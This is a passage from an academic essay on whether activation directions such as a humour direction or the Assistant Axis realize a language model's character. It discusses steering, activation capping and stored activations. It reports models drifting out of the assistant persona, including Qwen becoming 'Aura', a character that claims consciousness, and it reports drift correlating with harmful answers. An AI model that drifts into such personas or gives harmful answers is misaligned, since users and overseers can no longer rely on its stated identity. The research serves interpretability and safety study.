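The effect of steering depends on context in the finished models too. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B away from the assistant while it was playing various roles, it took on human and nonhuman characters about equally often. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman characters, and Qwen often invented a human past with a birthplace.

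When models drifted along the axis without steering, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. To test how position affects behavior, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 2,750 opening turns in various roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Position in the first turn correlated with harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for at most about 27% of the variation in those answers. We would expect roughly this if activity along the axis contributes to a character but is not enough for one.

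### Steering in late layers

In Qwen2.5-7B, the humour direction barely changes after layer 20, so a prompt that makes the model funny produces activity along much the same direction in the last layers as at layer 20. If that activity were enough to produce the character, an engineer could make the model tell jokes by adding it in those last layers.

But steering in late layers does very little. In the experiments that Beckmann and Butlin cite, steering worked best in a narrow band of central layers. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) left layer 29 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers out of their study because steering there had little effect on the text in preliminary tests.

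The reason is easiest to see after the final layer, where the model only has to turn a vector into a score for every token. Leaving normalization aside, adding αv at that point changes a token's score by

α(w·v)

where w is the list of weights that the model uses to score that token. The change is the same at every position in the reply. It could make "haha" more likely everywhere, but it couldn't set up a punchline in one sentence and deliver it in the next.

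Late activity therefore seems to be a sign of the character and not what realizes it, just as holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Beckmann and Butlin count the failure of late steering as evidence for their gateway hypothesis, because a direction that controls access to computations must be active before the model carries them out.

It isn't clear where "late" begins. Activation capping changed behaviour at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, about 70% to 89% of the way through each model. Layer 29 in Gemma falls within that range, but Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Capping also pulls a model back toward its default character, which may be easier than producing a new one so late.

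### Reading the user's words

A model processes the user's words with the same layers that it uses to write its own. Beckmann and Butlin wanted to know what happens to the model's character while it processes the user's words. They again used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into a character that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura. They measured activity along the Assistant Axis in two versions, one without intervention and one with capping only while the model was writing.

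While writing, the capped model stayed near the assistant's end of the axis and the other model drifted toward Aura. While reading the user's messages, the two models had nearly the same position on the axis. These positions should have differed if they reflected the model's own character, because one model was Aura and the other was the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis during the user's turn to represent the user. If so, a run could have Aura-like activity at the user's tokens while the model displays the assistant.

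The readings might instead reflect preparation for the next reply, which would fit the finding that the user's latest message predicts where that reply falls on the axis. Since the cap applied only during writing, both models may have prepared an Aura-like reply, which the cap then prevented in one of them. We could test this with a user who talks like a mystic but asks for a spreadsheet formula. The readings should be far from the assistant's end if the axis represents the user, and close to it if they reflect preparation for the reply.

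The study of Gemma-3-4B gives some reason to think preparation matters. Danilov and colleagues compared the model as the default Assistant, as a storyteller, and in four roles: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguished these settings, then steered along them. Four features in layer 9 could bring back the Assistant, so that the model began to discuss how it would play its role. Three of them did this even after the model had replied in character, but only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn. Activity along a direction while the model reads can therefore affect which character speaks next.

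These features are also active when the Assistant is absent. One is active whenever a user asks for a story, although the model normally tells the story. The strength of the steering may explain why the model behaves differently when steered, since the researchers steered at twice the highest activity they had recorded for each feature.

It can be hard to tell whether a character is absent. A feature that leads the model to comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the Assistant and for every role. Another, connected with being an AI, was active in 47% to 98.9% of the samples, depending on the role. One could say that the Assistant is absent from the roles despite this activity. Danilov and colleagues think the roles keep a core of the Assistant and add to it, whereas characters in stories mostly lack that core. But the users in these samples were expressing strong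 emotions, and a kind janitor would comfort them too. Activity along the comforting direction may be part of several characters without being enough for any of them.

### Prompts that steering doesn't move

Steering can fail even at a suitable layer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of two-choice questions. Each set covered one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. They steered a Llama model and a Qwen model at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the models favoured the matching answer, and fitted a straight line to the results. The vector works as intended if the slope is positive and has the opposite effect if it is negative.

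The slopes varied widely among questions about the same behaviour. For many behaviours the typical slope was close to zero, and in several sets almost half the questions had a negative slope. If activity along a direction realized a behaviour, it would be strange for more activity to make the behaviour less likely.

Some of these failures have little to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues labelled the fitting answer A as often as B, yet some vectors moved the models more easily toward answers labelled A and others toward those labelled B. A similar bias affected "Yes" and "No". Together, these biases explained a large part of the variation for some behaviours and little for others. If a vector's effect depends on such labels, the engineer may not have found a direction for the behaviour, so we can learn little from its failures about whether the right direction would be enough.

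Braun found a problem that exists even without steering. He gave Llama 2 texts ending in an answer that either fit the behaviour or didn't, and measured activity along the steering direction. He scaled the readings so that fitting answers averaged 1 and non-fitting answers averaged −1. The two groups of readings were clearly separate for behaviours that are easy to steer but overlapped considerably for those that are hard to steer, so a reading of 0.5 could come from either kind of answer.

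This is better evidence against sufficiency than a failed attempt at steering, because nobody has pushed the model into an unusual state. It isn't conclusive, because Braun supplied the answers instead of letting the model choose them. He concludes that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. One hypothesis he mentions is that the right direction changes with the topic or task.

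Changing the training prompts doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, every kind of prompt tested gave vectors that worked on average, but their effect varied greatly from one question to the next and was often the opposite of what was intended.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) separates steering failures by type, counting a run as a failure if the model's most probable next token isn't the target. In 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activation had a negative reading along the steering direction. These cases needn't be counterexamples, because the direction may still not be active in the relevant sense after steering. For example, if a reading starts at −8 and steering adds 5, the result is still negative, at −3. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model was highly sensitive to small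 changes in its activations.

The most troublesome cases are the 10% to 35% of failures that matched successes on every feature measured, because the same reading along the direction led to a different result. The target was still usually the second to fifth most probable token in these runs. If the power to joke consists in making jokes more probable, such a run may have some of that power. The results also concern single tokens, and a character may survive an occasional reply that is out of character.

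### What the model has stored

If the readings at the user's tokens don't reflect the model's character, something else must carry the character from one reply to the next. Beckmann and Butlin's second experiment suggests that stored activations do. When they edited the activations stored for Qwen's earlier turns but left the text of the conversation unchanged, Qwen stopped calling itself a ghost in the machine.

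The edit covered layers 32 to 47. Beckmann and Butlin also asked both versions 12 other questions, about conscious experience, the morality of AI and safety, and collected ten answers to each. A judge model rated the answers on a scale from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (Aura). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1.

So the words of a conversation don't determine the character on their own, even in a single model. Activity at the token the model is processing doesn't seem to determine it alone either, because the edit affected that activity only through what attention retrieved from earlier turns. The power to answer as Aura seems to lie partly in the stored activity and partly in the attention heads that retrieve it. The score didn't fall to 0, perhaps because the text still suggested Aura or because the edit was small.

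Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a character remains active during the user's turn because the model is poised to return to it, much as a comedian is still a comedian while listening to a heckler. The subset account can accept this, since having a power doesn't require using it. But the realizer would then have to include activity from earlier tokens, and would be a property of the whole run rather than of its state at one token.

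Both experiments are preliminary. They use one model and one kind of conversation, and they concern the Assistant Axis. Nobody has shown that stored activity along a humour direction similarly keeps a model funny.

### Adding conditions to the realizer

A defender of the humour direction can reply that none of these cases contains the realizer. As Baysan says of C-fibres in a Petri dish, a realizer can include the surroundings it needs. The realizer of the humorous character could therefore be activity along the direction at a certain layer, at the right token positions and in a suitable context. Philosophers sometimes call the central part of such a combination the core realizer and the whole the total realizer, and only the total realizer has to be sufficient for the character.

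The table shows how the total realizer grows with each condition.

| Counterexample | Added condition | What the realizer now includes |
|---|---|---|
| Steered base models describe human helpers | The model has gone through post-training | The direction and a particular set of weights |
| Late steering has little effect | The activity occurs early enough | Activity at certain layers and the processing that follows |
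| The axis may represent the user during the user's turn | The activity is at the model's own tokens | A pattern of current and stored activity across the conversation |
| Some prompts don't respond or respond the wrong way | The context is suitable | Other things that the run represents |

The condition about layers is a minor concession. We can state it before the test, it is the same for every run, and it is needed because later layers have to use the activity.

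The condition about tokens requires a larger concession. A 200-token reply has 3,200 separate readings along the direction, one per token at each of 16 layers. They all lie along one direction, or each layer's version of it, but a character may depend on how they are arranged. For example, humour readings might have to peak at the punchlines. In that case the realizer is the pattern of readings along the direction, rather than the direction itself.

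The condition about context is the hardest for the defender to meet. If "suitable" just means that the character appears, no failure can count against the direction, so the defender needs a description of suitable contexts that we can check in advance. Braun's measure of separation is a good start, but it identifies suitable behaviours, not suitable prompts. The reading before steering helps with individual prompts, but it can't rule out failures that look just like successes. To exclude those, the defender would have to add features that nobody has identified yet. If we keep adding features until no exceptions remain, we may end up with most of the run's state, which would be enough for the character whether or not the humour direction has a special role.

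The reply about recycling was already funny at a multiplier of 0 because the prompt asked for humour. A total realizer that includes that prompt may be sufficient for the character even if the vector contributes nothing. We could check this by keeping the prompt and removing the activity along the direction. If the jokes disappeared, the direction would be a necessary part of that realizer. If the model kept joking, something else in its state would have to realize the character, at least in that run.
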